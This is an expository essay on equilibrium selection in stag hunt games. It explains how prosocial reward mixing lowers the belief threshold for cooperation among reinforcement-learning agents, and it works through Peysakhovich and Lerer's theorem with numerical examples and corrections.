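# Prosocial reward mixing and equilibrium selection in stag hunt games

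## The stag hunt and why learners settle for the safe outcome

The stag hunt is a two-player game in which both players do best if they cooperate on something risky, but either can choose a safe option that doesn't depend on the other. The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which hunters lie in wait for a stag that they can only catch together, and a hare runs past that any of them could catch alone. Philosophers and economists use the game as a model of social cooperation. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use it to test whether the programs find the better of two stable outcomes. Often they don't, and neither do people in laboratory versions with larger groups. One proposed remedy is prosocial reward mixing, in which the designer trains an agent on a weighted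 sum of its own reward and its partner's. The method is motivated by the puzzle that agents learning only from their own rewards miss the better outcome even though nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates.

### The game and its two equilibria

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) replaces the hare with mushrooms, so each player either hunts or forages. Four payoff values describe the game. Each cell below lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

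| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | h, h | g, c |
| **Agent forages** | c, g | m, m |

If both players hunt the stag, each gets h. If only one hunts, the stag gores her and she gets g, while the partner who forages gets c. If both forage, each gets m. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the game a generalized stag hunt whenever h > c ≥ m > g. For example, if h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −4, foraging always yields 1, hunting together yields 2 each, and hunting alone yields −4.

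A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Without randomised play, the stag hunt has two. If both players hunt, a player who switches to foraging drops from 2 to 1. If both forage, a player who switches to hunting drops from 1 to −4. The mismatched pairs are not equilibria, because the lone hunter would gain 5 by switching to foraging and the forager would gain 1 by switching to hunting.

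In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Players need some further device to sustain cooperation, such as punishing defectors in later rounds. But in a stag hunt, players already have reason to cooperate once enough others do, as Golman and Page (2009) point out in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*.

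*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, sets out two criteria for choosing between the two stable outcomes. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In a stag hunt this is always joint hunting. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. Harsanyi and Selten measured this by what each player would lose by deviating from the equilibrium alone. In the example, a player loses 1 by deviating from joint hunting and 5 by deviating from joint foraging. The product of the two players' losses is 1 for hunting and 25 for foraging, so joint foraging is risk-dominant because its product is larger. Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players should follow payoff dominance where the criteria conflict, but in 1995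 Harsanyi abandoned that view in favour of risk dominance.

### How sure an agent must be before it hunts

Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability p. Hunting then pays ph + (1 − p)g on average and foraging pays pc + (1 − p)m. Hunting is at least as good when

p(h − c) ≥ (1 − p)(m − g),

and the lowest p that satisfies this is the belief threshold:

p* = (m − g) / (h + m − g − c).

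The numerator is the loss from hunting when the partner forages. The denominator is that loss plus h − c, the loss from foraging when the partner hunts. With the example's payoffs, p* = 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6. An agent that puts its partner's chance of hunting at 80% should still forage, because hunting would bring it 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, while foraging brings 1.

The threshold p* also shows which outcome is risk-dominant in symmetric games with two actions. A player with no idea what the other will do sets p to one half. If p* is below one half, that player hunts, and joint hunting is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. If p* is above one half, foraging is risk-dominant. In a footnote, Peysakhovich and Lerer reverse this condition and call hunting risk-dominant when p* exceeds one half. This looks like a mistake, since the same footnote correctly equates risk dominance with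 the larger basin of attraction. Their results do not depend on it.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain it with a simple model. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, makes the best choice given that belief, and then shifts the belief toward what the partner did. If both agents start above p*, both hunt, grow more confident in each other, and keep hunting, while if both start below p*, they forage and grow less confident. When one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on how fast each revises its belief.

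In the example, if every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely, both agents start above 5/6 in only 1 case in 36. Both start below it in 25 of the 36, or about 69%. In the remaining 28%, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

### What learning from one's own reward does

Most learning programs do not explicitly model one another. They are usually trained by reactive learning, in which each agent improves its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that this works very well in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The guarantee is weaker in other games. If all the agents learn this way and settle on fixed choices, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but it may be the poor one.

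Policy gradient is the most common form of reactive learning in this literature. The agent chooses its actions at random with adjustable probabilities, plays, and then changes the probabilities a little in whatever direction raises its average reward. For the stag hunt one can write that direction down exactly. Let x be the agent's probability of hunting and y its partner's. The agent's average reward is

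U = xy·h + x(1 − y)·g + (1 − x)y·c + (1 − x)(1 − y)·m.

Its slope with respect to x, which is the gradient the agent climbs, is

∂U/∂x = y(h − c) − (1 − y)(m − g) = (h + m − g − c)(y − p*).

The factor in front is positive in every generalized stag hunt, so the slope's sign depends only on whether the partner currently hunts more or less often than p*. The threshold that applied to beliefs now applies to the partner's behaviour, even though the agent holds no beliefs. Many programs adjust an underlying score and convert it into a probability using the "softmax" method. This multiplies the slope by x(1 − x), which changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

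Suppose two agents both start at 50:50, as untrained agents roughly do. Against such a partner, hunting brings 2 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of −1, while foraging brings 1. The difference is the slope, 6(y − 5/6) in the example, which equals −2 at y = 0.5. Each agent therefore learns to hunt a little less, which makes hunting a worse choice for the other. By the time both hunt a quarter of the time, the slope has steepened to −3.5. With a step size of 0.01 and exact gradients, the pair stops hunting altogether after 16 updates, even though each agent responded correctly at every step to a partner that was unreliable at the time.

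Two agents that both hunt with probability exactly 5/6 would stay there, since the slope is zero for both. This is the game's third equilibrium, the randomised one. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave it out of their analysis because it is so unstable. The formula confirms this instability. If both agents hunt slightly more often than 5/6, they move to joint hunting, and if both hunt slightly less often, they move to joint foraging.

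The same formula covers cases where one agent starts above the threshold and the other below. If both take small steps of equal size along the exact gradient, the gap between them shrinks while x + y moves away from 2p*, so they end up hunting if x + y starts above 2p*. In the example the sum must exceed 5/3, so a pair starting at 0.95 and 0.75 ends up hunting, but a pair starting at 0.95 and 0.65 does not. When p* is at least one half, the share of starting points in the unit square that lead to joint hunting is 2(1 − p*)², which is 1/18, or 5.6%, in this example. With softmax or unequal step sizes, the boundary would bend or tilt and the share would change. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper bound that equals 11/36, about 31%, for these payoffs, so the share could not rise above that.

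Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, start from a 2022 result by Giannou and colleagues that policy gradient converges to a sufficiently stable equilibrium if it begins close enough to it. That result does not determine which equilibrium a pair reaches from an arbitrary start. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore ran ordinary policy gradient on a small stag hunt from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies, and 27.0% of the grid led to cooperation. This is well above the earlier 5.6%, but the share depends on the payoffs, so the two figures do not estimate the same quantity.

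An agent's attitude to risk can also affect which outcome it settles on. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) includes a stag hunt played over many steps, with stage payoffs of 4 for joint hunting, 2 for taking the hare and 0 for hunting alone. By the formula above, p* for a single round is one half, so neither outcome risk-dominates the other, although the paper labels joint hare-hunting "risk dominant". The more risk-averse learners settled on the hare, with team returns near 20, and the less risk-averse ones settled on the stag, with returns near 60. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the hare hunters kept most of their returns, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. An agent that expects erratic partners therefore has reason to prefer the safe outcome.

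### Why rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant outcome

Economists had reached a related conclusion in 1993 by studying large populations that play the game repeatedly, mostly sensibly but with occasional errors. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite population in which successful strategies spread and any player may "mutate" to another action at any time. In Young's (1993) model, from *The Evolution of Conventions*, players see an incomplete record of past games and choose the best reply to it, but occasionally make mistakes.

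Without errors, both kinds of population stay at whichever equilibrium they reach first, so the outcome depends on their history. Errors eventually move a population out of any equilibrium. As the error rate goes to zero in symmetric games with two actions, the population comes to spend almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if everyone earns less there.

A population leaves joint hunting far more easily than it returns to it, because leaving takes fewer simultaneous mistakes. With 60 players and the example's payoffs, hunting stays worthwhile as long as about five sixths of the others hunt. If all 60 are hunting, roughly 10 must forage by mistake in the same period before the rest do better by foraging too. If all 60 are foraging, roughly 50 must hunt by mistake in the same period before hunting becomes the better reply. When each player errs independently with probability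 1 in 100, ten simultaneous mistakes are about 10⁸⁰ times as likely as fifty.

At that error rate, exactly ten mistakes in one period happen about once in two billion periods, so a population that begins by hunting would keep hunting for longer than any experiment or training run could last. The 1993 theorems describe an extremely long run, and for most practical purposes the starting point matters more. For a pair of learning agents, the forecast is much the same whether it is based on the long run or the starting point, because a threshold p* above one half means both a smaller basin for hunting and fewer mistakes needed to leave it.

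The prediction that a population settles at the risk-dominant equilibrium also requires errors to be about equally rare everywhere. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) objected that this is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of mutations as experiments, because players who already earn the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment. In their example, two players get 8 each at the better equilibrium and 6 each at the risk-dominant one. Players err with probability ε near the risk-dominant equilibrium and ε^a near the better one. If a is above 3/2, a large population spends nearly all its time at the better equilibrium. They also prove that suitably chosen small error rates can produce any long-run outcome that the error-free process allows.

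How far this weakens the 1993 results depends on the payoffs. Multiplying the error rates by constants, say by making satisfied players half as likely to slip, doesn't change which outcome is selected, because one rate has to approach zero faster than the other. Applied to the running example, Bergin and Lipman's argument implies that the exponent a would have to exceed p*/(1 − p*) = 5 for joint hunting to be selected. If foragers err one time in ten, hunters could err no more than about once in 100,000. A modest difference in care would not be enough here, though it might be in a game with p* only just above one half.

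Smaller changes to the model also matter. Hurkens (1995) altered Young's set-up so that a player may draw the same past game several times when sampling the record. One mistake can then dominate a player's sample. Bokrantz (2010) explains in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* that, as a result, both equilibria of a stag hunt survive in the limit. Young's result also applies only to games with two actions per player. In larger games, the equilibrium that survives rare errors may not be the risk-dominant one.

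With more than two actions, the outcome can depend on the learning rule. Golman and Page analyze a population game with two different stags and one hare, in which the hare always pays 3 and each stag pays 1 plus 5 times the share of the population hunting it. A stag pays more than the hare once more than 40% of players hunt it. If players always switch to the best reply, everyone ends up hunting the hare whenever fewer than 40% initially hunt each stag, which is the case in 32% of all possible starting mixes. If players instead copy those earning more than average, some of these populations end up hunting a stag, because a stag can gain hunters while the hare is still the best reply.

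### Payoffs that nobody ends up receiving

Once a pair has settled down, it receives either h or m in every round, never g or c. But g and c both enter p*, so they affect where the pair settles. Peysakhovich and Lerer stress this point, which is easy to illustrate by holding h = 2 and c = m = 1 and changing only g, the payoff for hunting alone.

| g | p* | Risk-dominant outcome | Starting points that lead to joint hunting |
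|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | hunting | 78% |
| 0 | 1/2 | neither | 50% |
| −1 | 2/3 | foraging | 22% |
| −4 | 5/6 | foraging | 5.6% |
| −9 | 10/11 | foraging | 1.7% |

The values in the last column are calculated rather than measured in experiments, assuming exact gradients, small and equal steps, and starting probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. In every row, joint hunting has a payoff of 2 and joint foraging has a payoff of 1, so the five games look identical if we compare only their equilibria.

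Raising the payoff c also raises p*, because a player then loses less by staying at home while the partner hunts. In the running example, raising c from 1 to 1.5 lifts p* from 5/6 to 10/11, the same increase as lowering g from −4 to −9.

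## How valuing a partner's reward changes which equilibrium is reached

The payoffs for mismatched choices, g and c, help determine which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches. Prosocial reward mixing changes these two payoffs in an agent's training objective and leaves the other two unchanged. The game itself stays the same, so an agent that hunts alone still earns −4 in the running example, but its learning algorithm now optimizes a mix of that payoff and its partner's.

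### The mixed payoffs

Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

U_i = (1 − α)R_i + αR_j,

where R_i is the agent's own reward, R_j is its partner's, and α is the prosociality weight. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 is selfless. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider weights up to 0.5. In that range an agent gives up reward only if its partner gains at least as much as it loses. At α = 0.7, by contrast, an agent would accept a loss of 2 to bring its partner a gain of 1.

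The agent's objective then has these values:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | h | g + α(c − g) |
| **Agent forages** | c − α(c − g) | m |

When both agents make the same choice, they earn the same reward, so mixing leaves h and m unchanged. When their choices differ, the hunter earns g and the forager earns c, and mixing moves each value toward the other by α(c − g). In the running example c − g is 5, so at α = 0.5 both mismatched entries become −1.5. The mixed reward for hunting alone is higher than g because the agent also counts half of what its partner gathers. The mixed reward for foraging while the partner hunts is lower than c because the agent also counts half of the partner's injury.

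### How the belief threshold falls

With these payoffs, an agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p does at least as well by hunting when

p[h − c + α(c − g)] ≥ (1 − p)[m − g − α(c − g)].

The new belief threshold is the right-hand bracket divided by the sum of the two brackets. The α terms cancel in that sum, which leaves

p*(α) = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

Since α appears only in the numerator, the threshold falls linearly as α rises. For the running example it is 5(1 − α)/6, which is 5/6 for a selfish agent, 5/12 at α = 0.5 and zero only at α = 1.

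The same change appears in the gradient. If the partner hunts with probability y, the slope of the agent's objective with respect to its own probability of hunting is

(h + m − g − c)(y − p*) + α(c − g),

where p* is the selfish threshold. Mixing therefore adds a constant push toward hunting, of the same size whatever the partner is doing. For two untrained agents at 50:50 in the example, the extra push at α = 0.5 is 2.5. This turns the selfish slope of −2 into +0.5, so they learn to hunt.

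### The theorem and its proof

Peysakhovich and Lerer claim in Theorem 1 that, in generalized stag hunts, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either agent's prosocial weight α rises. They also claim that at some value of α, one agent's prosociality is enough to make joint hunting the only attractor.

They first prove that, whatever the two agents' weights, joint hunting remains an equilibrium and a mismatched pair never becomes one. If the partner hunts, an agent gets h by hunting and c − α(c − g) by foraging. The second amount is never more than c, which is less than h, so hunting is the best reply to a hunter at every α. The forager in a mismatched pair would therefore always gain by joining the hunter. Joint foraging remains an equilibrium until α is large enough for a lone hunter's mixed payoff to exceed m.

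The comparison is therefore still between the same two basins, and most of it follows from the formula for p*(α). Because c is greater than g, a higher α lowers the threshold, so more starting points have both agents above their thresholds and fewer have both below.

The published proof doesn't cover starting points with one agent above its threshold and the other below, but a short argument does. If the belief-learning process runs twice from the same starting beliefs, with a higher α for one agent in the second run, that agent hunts in the first round of the second run if it did so in the first run, and perhaps also if it didn't. Its partner then sees at least as much hunting as in the first run, becomes at least as confident, and hunts at least as often. The same holds in every later round, so a starting point that led to joint hunting still does. This requires a learning rule under which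 more initial confidence and more observed hunting never leave an agent less confident afterwards. Ordinary averaging meets this condition.

For the second claim, Peysakhovich and Lerer set p*(α) to zero and obtain

α* = (m − g)/(c − g).

At this weight, hunting is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than foraging and sometimes better. If an agent always hunts, its partner does best to hunt too. An earlier version of the paper places α* strictly between 0 and 1. The later proof correctly allows α* to equal 1, since the definition of the game permits c = m.

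The running example is such a case. Only a selfless agent reaches α*, and even then it is indifferent when its partner forages, because the partner gets 1 either way. This tie can stop a gradient learner. Suppose a selfless agent and a selfish partner both start out hunting 20% of the time and follow exact gradients in small steps of equal size. The selfless agent's slope is 6y, which shrinks as the partner hunts less. By the time the partner stops hunting, the selfless agent hunts only about 23% of the time and its slope is zero, so the pair stays there. If the partner still hunted occasionally at random, the slope would stay positive and the selfless agent would hunt more and more until its partner had reason to follow. Peysakhovich and Lerer include such random choices when they train agents on the matrix game, so their experiments avoid the tie.

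### Games with more than two actions

A corollary extends the second claim to symmetric games with N actions. It applies when the only equilibria without randomised play are those in which both players choose the same action, and any two of the actions, taken alone, form a generalized stag hunt. According to the corollary, if either player's weight on the partner's reward is above some threshold, learning can converge only to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

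The appendix ranks the actions by their payoff when both players choose the same one, and claims that some α below 1 makes each action weakly dominate every lower-ranked action. This is false even with two actions when c = m. In the running example, a lone hunter's mixed payoff at α = 0.99 is −4 + 4.95 = 0.95, which is less than the 1 it would get by foraging, and hunting alone also falls short at every other α below 1. The claim holds only if c is strictly greater than m for every pair of actions. The failure is small in practice, because at α = 0.99 an agent hunts if it believes there is at least a 1% chance that its partner will hunt.

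Three actions create a further difficulty. The proof compares two actions only against a partner who plays one of those two, but the partner might play the third. In the game below, each cell gives the agent's own payoff.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | 3 | 5 | 2 |

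Every pair of actions here forms a generalized stag hunt with c strictly above m. But if the partner plays C, the agent gets 0 from either A or B, while its partner gets 3 if the agent plays A and 5 if it plays B. An agent that gives its partner's reward any weight α above zero then prefers B, so A does not dominate B.

The corollary's conclusion can still hold if the players get there in steps. Once α exceeds 6/7, the prosocial agent's best reply to C is B, and its best reply to B is A. A selfish partner's best reply is always to match the prosocial agent's action. If the two take turns replying, they move from C to B and then to A, where neither has a reason to switch. The same argument works for other games that meet the corollary's conditions, as long as c is strictly greater than m in every pair and α is close enough to 1.

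At lower weights, several equilibria remain, and no single threshold separates their basins. In *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, Golman and Page (2009) construct symmetric three-action games in which the basins under two standard learning rules hardly overlap. To know whether a moderate α helps in a larger game, a designer therefore has to specify how the agents learn.

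### Why one prosocial agent can move a selfish partner

A designer can often change only how one of the agents learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer pose this problem for an agent that must enter an unfamiliar environment alongside other learners. Making that agent prosocial can help because mixing leaves h and m unchanged. The prosocial agent and its selfish partner both still prefer joint hunting to joint foraging, so they have no conflict over which of the two equilibria to reach.

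The prosocial agent hunts at confidence levels where a selfish agent would forage. Its partner sees more hunting and becomes more confident that the agent will hunt. Once that confidence passes 5/6, which is still the partner's threshold in the example, hunting is its best reply even if it cares only about its own reward. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same approach would backfire because a selfish partner would still defect.

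However, the prosocial agent has to keep hunting long enough for its partner to start hunting too. Suppose each agent starts out 70% sure that the other will hunt. Two selfish agents would forage from the first round onward. If one of them instead has α = 0.5, its threshold for hunting is 5/12 (about 0.417), so it hunts while its partner forages. After each such round, the selfish agent becomes more confident that its partner will hunt, and the prosocial agent becomes less confident.

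Suppose both agents start with a 70% belief that their partner will hunt, and each round they close a tenth of the gap between their belief and what they have just seen. After five rounds, the selfish agent's belief has risen to 82.3%, just short of the 83.3% it needs to hunt, and the prosocial agent's has fallen to 41.3%, just under its own threshold. Both now forage, so the attempt fails by about one round. If both had started at 75%, the selfish agent would have begun to hunt after four rounds, while the prosocial agent was still hunting. The attempt also succeeds from 70%, after three rounds, if the selfish agent closes a fifth of the gap each round instead of a tenth.

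### The square of starting beliefs

To see how often each outcome occurs, we can use a square with one agent's starting belief along each axis and treat every point as equally likely. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) similarly measures basins by the share of uniformly drawn starting points that lead to each equilibrium. The two thresholds divide the square into four rectangles, and the outcome is undecided in the two where only one agent starts above its threshold.

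The table gives the shares for the running example. Its last two columns show how much of the whole square ends in joint hunting under two learning rules. Under the first rule, both agents revise their beliefs in small steps at the same rate. Under the second, both follow exact gradients in small steps of equal size, and the sides of the square represent their starting probabilities of hunting. All the figures are calculations, not experimental results.

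| Weights of the two agents | Both above threshold | Both below threshold | Undecided | Joint hunting, belief learning | Joint hunting, gradient learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 27.8% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 and 0 | 9.7% | 34.7% | 55.6% | 17.5% | 28.1% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 34.0% | 17.4% | 48.6% | 70.2% | 65.3% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the region that is certain to end in foraging, from 69.4% to 34.7%. Most of the area removed from that region becomes undecided. In nearly nine tenths of the undecided region, the prosocial agent hunts at first while the selfish one forages, as in the example of the two agents that start at 70%. Gradient learning leads to joint hunting in more of these cases than belief learning does. With two prosocial agents, belief learning leads to joint hunting slightly more often than gradient learning.

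This dependence on the learning rule is consistent with another result in Golman and Page's paper, that basins in symmetric two-by-two games are the same under a wide range of rules. That result applies to a single population, which can be described by one number, the share of its members that hunt. Every reasonable rule raises that share when it is above p* and lowers it when it is below. Two separate agents need two numbers, which can lie on opposite sides of their thresholds, so the learning rule can affect which equilibrium they reach.

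Giving the agents different weights also makes the game asymmetric, so comparing a single threshold with one half no longer identifies the risk-dominant equilibrium. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare risk dominance with two other criteria for such games. One selects the equilibrium that learning reaches when both players start at 50:50 between their two actions, and the other selects the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction. They apply both to replicator dynamics, in which an action becomes more frequent in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average.

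With one agent at α = 0.5 and the other selfish, all three criteria still favour foraging in the running example. The product of the losses from deviating alone is 3.5 for joint hunting and 12.5 for joint foraging. Under gradient learning from a 50:50 start, the prosocial agent's probability of hunting rises to about 51% and then falls, because its partner has by then become too unlikely to hunt. One moderately prosocial agent makes joint hunting several times more likely over the whole square of starting points, but a typical untrained pair still ends up foraging in this game.

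A designer who cares only about the agent's own reward can still benefit from making it prosocial. Joint hunting gives each agent a reward of 2 and joint foraging gives 1, so under gradient learning the average reward after convergence is 1.06 with two selfish agents and 1.28 when the designer's agent has α = 0.5. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise conclude from their theorem that an agent in a generalized stag hunt can raise its own expected payoff after convergence by becoming more prosocial. These averages exclude the agent's losses before convergence. In the failed attempt from 70%, the prosocial agent earned −4 in each of five rounds.

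### Two precursors from 2008

The idea that concern for a partner can replace more complicated reasoning in a stag hunt predates the 2017 theorem. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) modelled hunters who differ in how deeply they reason about each other. Hunters at the lowest level ignore their partner's goals, those at the next level assume their partner ignores their goals, and so on. In a simulated hunt with a stag and a rabbit, low-level pairs went after the rabbit and high-level pairs went after the stag.

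Yoshida and colleagues then rearranged the equations to find what rewards would make the simplest hunters behave like the most sophisticated ones. Under these rewards, situations that benefit the partner become attractive in themselves. They call the added reward "prosocial utility". They infer it from behaviour that is already cooperative, and it varies between situations. Peysakhovich and Lerer instead fix a weight in advance and calculate how it changes the basins. The equivalence between simple altruists and sophisticated reasoners holds only at equilibrium. Before then, a sophisticated hunter adjusts its strategy to its opponent, while the altruist keeps to the same one.

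*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) provides a precedent for changing only one learner. It uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. One agent started with estimates taken from "Pavlov", a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and otherwise defects. The other was an ordinary Q-learner.

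Over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each, shaping helped mainly by reducing the number of runs that went badly. Near the end of training, the shaped agent's average reward was 2.25 at the 25th percentile of runs, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped agent against the same kind of partner. Both medians were about 2.78. An agent that always cooperated earned a median of 0.1 because its partner learned to exploit it.

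Babes and colleagues gave no weight to the partner's reward. Their reward shaping changes the agent's early behaviour but not its best final behaviour, so the agent still learned to defect against a partner that always cooperated. Prosocial mixing, by contrast, permanently changes the objective. Both methods depend on the partner adapting in time. Babes and colleagues report that if the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent ends up following it and loses its advantage.

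## How much prosociality is enough

How much prosociality is enough depends on the designer's aim. Any weight above zero makes joint hunting more likely, which may be all the designer wants. A more demanding aim is to make joint hunting risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a pair that starts out undecided. The most demanding is to make hunting dominant, so that it is an agent's best choice whatever its partner does. The weights needed for these last two aims can be calculated from the payoffs. In the running example, risk dominance requires a weight of 0.4 and dominance requires a weight of 1.

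### Making joint hunting risk-dominant

Small weights help only a little. If both agents in the running example have α = 0.1, the belief threshold falls from 5/6 to 3/4. Under exact gradient learning in small, equal steps, the share of starting points that lead to joint hunting rises from 5.6% to 12.5%. It reaches 22% at α = 0.2 and 35% at α = 0.3. The threshold is still above one half at all of these weights, so two untrained agents that start at 50:50 end up foraging.

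Two agents with the same weight still face a symmetric game, in which joint hunting is risk-dominant when p*(α) is below one half. By the formula for the threshold, this requires

2[(m − g) − α(c − g)] < h + m − g − c,

which rearranges to

α > [(m − g) − (h − c)] / [2(c − g)].

If h − c is larger than m − g, the right-hand side is negative and no mixing is needed. In the running example, h − c = 1 and m − g = 5, so each agent needs a weight above (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4.

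This threshold is always below 0.5, by (h − m)/[2(c − g)], which is positive because h is greater than m. At α = 0.5 both agents have the same objective, the average of their rewards, so a mismatch gives each of them (c + g)/2, whichever one hunted. An agent that leaves joint hunting then loses h − (c + g)/2, while one that leaves joint foraging loses only m − (c + g)/2. Equal weighting therefore always makes the payoff-dominant outcome risk-dominant too.

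The margin can be very thin, however. At equal weighting the belief threshold is

p*(0.5) = 1/2 − (h − m) / [2(h + m − g − c)],

which approaches one half as the penalty for hunting alone grows. The table below keeps h = 2 and c = m = 1 and changes only g. Its last column assumes exact gradients in small, equal steps.

| g | Weight each agent must exceed for risk dominance | p* at α = 0 | p* at α = 0.5 | Starting points that lead to joint hunting at α = 0.5 |
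|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 87.5% |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 78% |
| −4 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 65% |
| −9 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 59% |
| −99 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 51% |

These figures probably overstate how well equal weighting works when the penalty is large. For two agents at 50:50 with α = 0.5, the slope toward hunting is (h − m)/2, which is 0.5 in every row, but the payoffs vary more as the penalty grows. At g = −99, a mismatch gives both agents −49. Hunting then yields either 2 or −49, an average of −23.5, and foraging yields either 1 or −49, an average of −24. An agent that learns from sampled rounds has to detect a difference of 0.5 in average payoff when individual payoffs vary by about 50.

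### Two agents with different weights

When the weights differ, risk dominance depends on Harsanyi and Selten's product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. An agent with weight αᵢ loses Lᵢ = h − c + αᵢ(c − g) by leaving joint hunting and m − g − αᵢ(c − g) by leaving joint foraging. These two losses always add up to h + m − g − c, whatever the weight. Writing D for that sum, joint hunting is risk-dominant when

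L₁L₂ > (D − L₁)(D − L₂).

Multiplying out the right-hand side and cancelling L₁L₂ leaves L₁ + L₂ > D, or in terms of the weights

α₁ + α₂ > [(m − g) − (h − c)] / (c − g).

Only the sum of the weights matters. In the running example it must exceed 0.8, so the weights can be just above 0.4 each, or just above 0.8 for one agent with a selfish partner. The right-hand side is always below 1, so one agent can in principle supply the whole amount. (The test presupposes that joint foraging is still an equilibrium. If either agent's weight is high enough to rule that out, there is nothing left to compare.)

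The sum of the weights also determines how often some kinds of learning lead to joint hunting. Under exact gradients in small, equal steps, a pair ends up hunting if its two starting probabilities add up to more than its two thresholds, and the sum of the thresholds depends only on α₁ + α₂. When the weights add up to 0.8, half of all starting points lead to joint hunting, however the agents divide the weight. Agents that revise beliefs in small steps at equal rates also reach joint hunting from half of all starting beliefs at that sum, but at other sums that share depends on how they divide the weight. If the weights add up to 0.5, these belief learners end up hunting from 22.5% of starting beliefs when they share the weight equally and from 17.5% when one agent has all of it.

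Concentrating the prosocial weight in one agent also makes learning to hunt together more precarious. If one gradient learner has α = 0.85, its partner is selfish, and both start out hunting half the time, the partner at first hunts less. Its probability of hunting drops to about 30% and starts to rise again only once the prosocial agent hunts more than five sixths of the time. If the weight is split evenly, with 0.425 for each agent, both hunt more from the first update onward.

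### Making hunting the best choice whatever the partner does

An agent no longer needs any confidence in its partner once α reaches

α* = (m − g) / (c − g),

the weight at which Peysakhovich and Lerer find a belief threshold of zero in proving their theorem.

This weight exceeds 0.5 whenever 2m > c + g, that is, whenever two foragers earn more in total than a lone hunter and a forager. An agent with α = 0.5 values both players' payoffs equally, so it will switch from joint foraging to hunting alone only if the switch raises their total. In the running example, the switch cuts the total from 2 to −3. A pair with α = 0.5 that is already foraging therefore keeps foraging, even though joint hunting is now risk-dominant.

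In the traditional story, a hare is worth the same whether or not the other hunter is waiting for the stag, so c = m and α* = 1. α* is lower only if a forager does better alone, perhaps because two foragers would compete for the same mushrooms. In the running example, raising c from 1 to 1.5 lowers α* only to 0.91. Lowering α* to 0.5 would require a c of 6, and h would have to be above 6 for the game to remain a stag hunt.

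Failing to reach dominance may not matter much if both agents' weights are high. With α = 0.8 for both agents in the running example, 94% of starting points lead to joint hunting under gradient learning. But the pair could still start among the remaining 6%, or be pushed there later.

### Two published measures of the gap between self-interest and cooperation

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider players who sign a contract to keep a share s of their own rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. The symmetrical self-interest level s* is the largest s at which cooperating is dominant. With two players, player i receives sRᵢ + (1 − s)Rⱼ, which is the prosocial objective with α = 1 − s.

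Willis and colleagues' stag hunt has s* = 2/3, so α = 1/3. A player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if both take the same action, so h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0. The formula for dominance gives the same answer, (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. At exactly this weight, a player whose partner forages is indifferent between the two actions, so they call cooperation weakly dominant there.

That game is a mild case because a selfish player loses 1 whether they hunt while the other forages or forage while the other hunts. p* is therefore one half without any mixing. This is true of every two-player stag hunt in the same family, because the bonus for matching the partner's action determines both losses. Foraging is never risk-dominant in these games, so the value of 2/3 is no guide to a stag hunt with a severe penalty for hunting alone.

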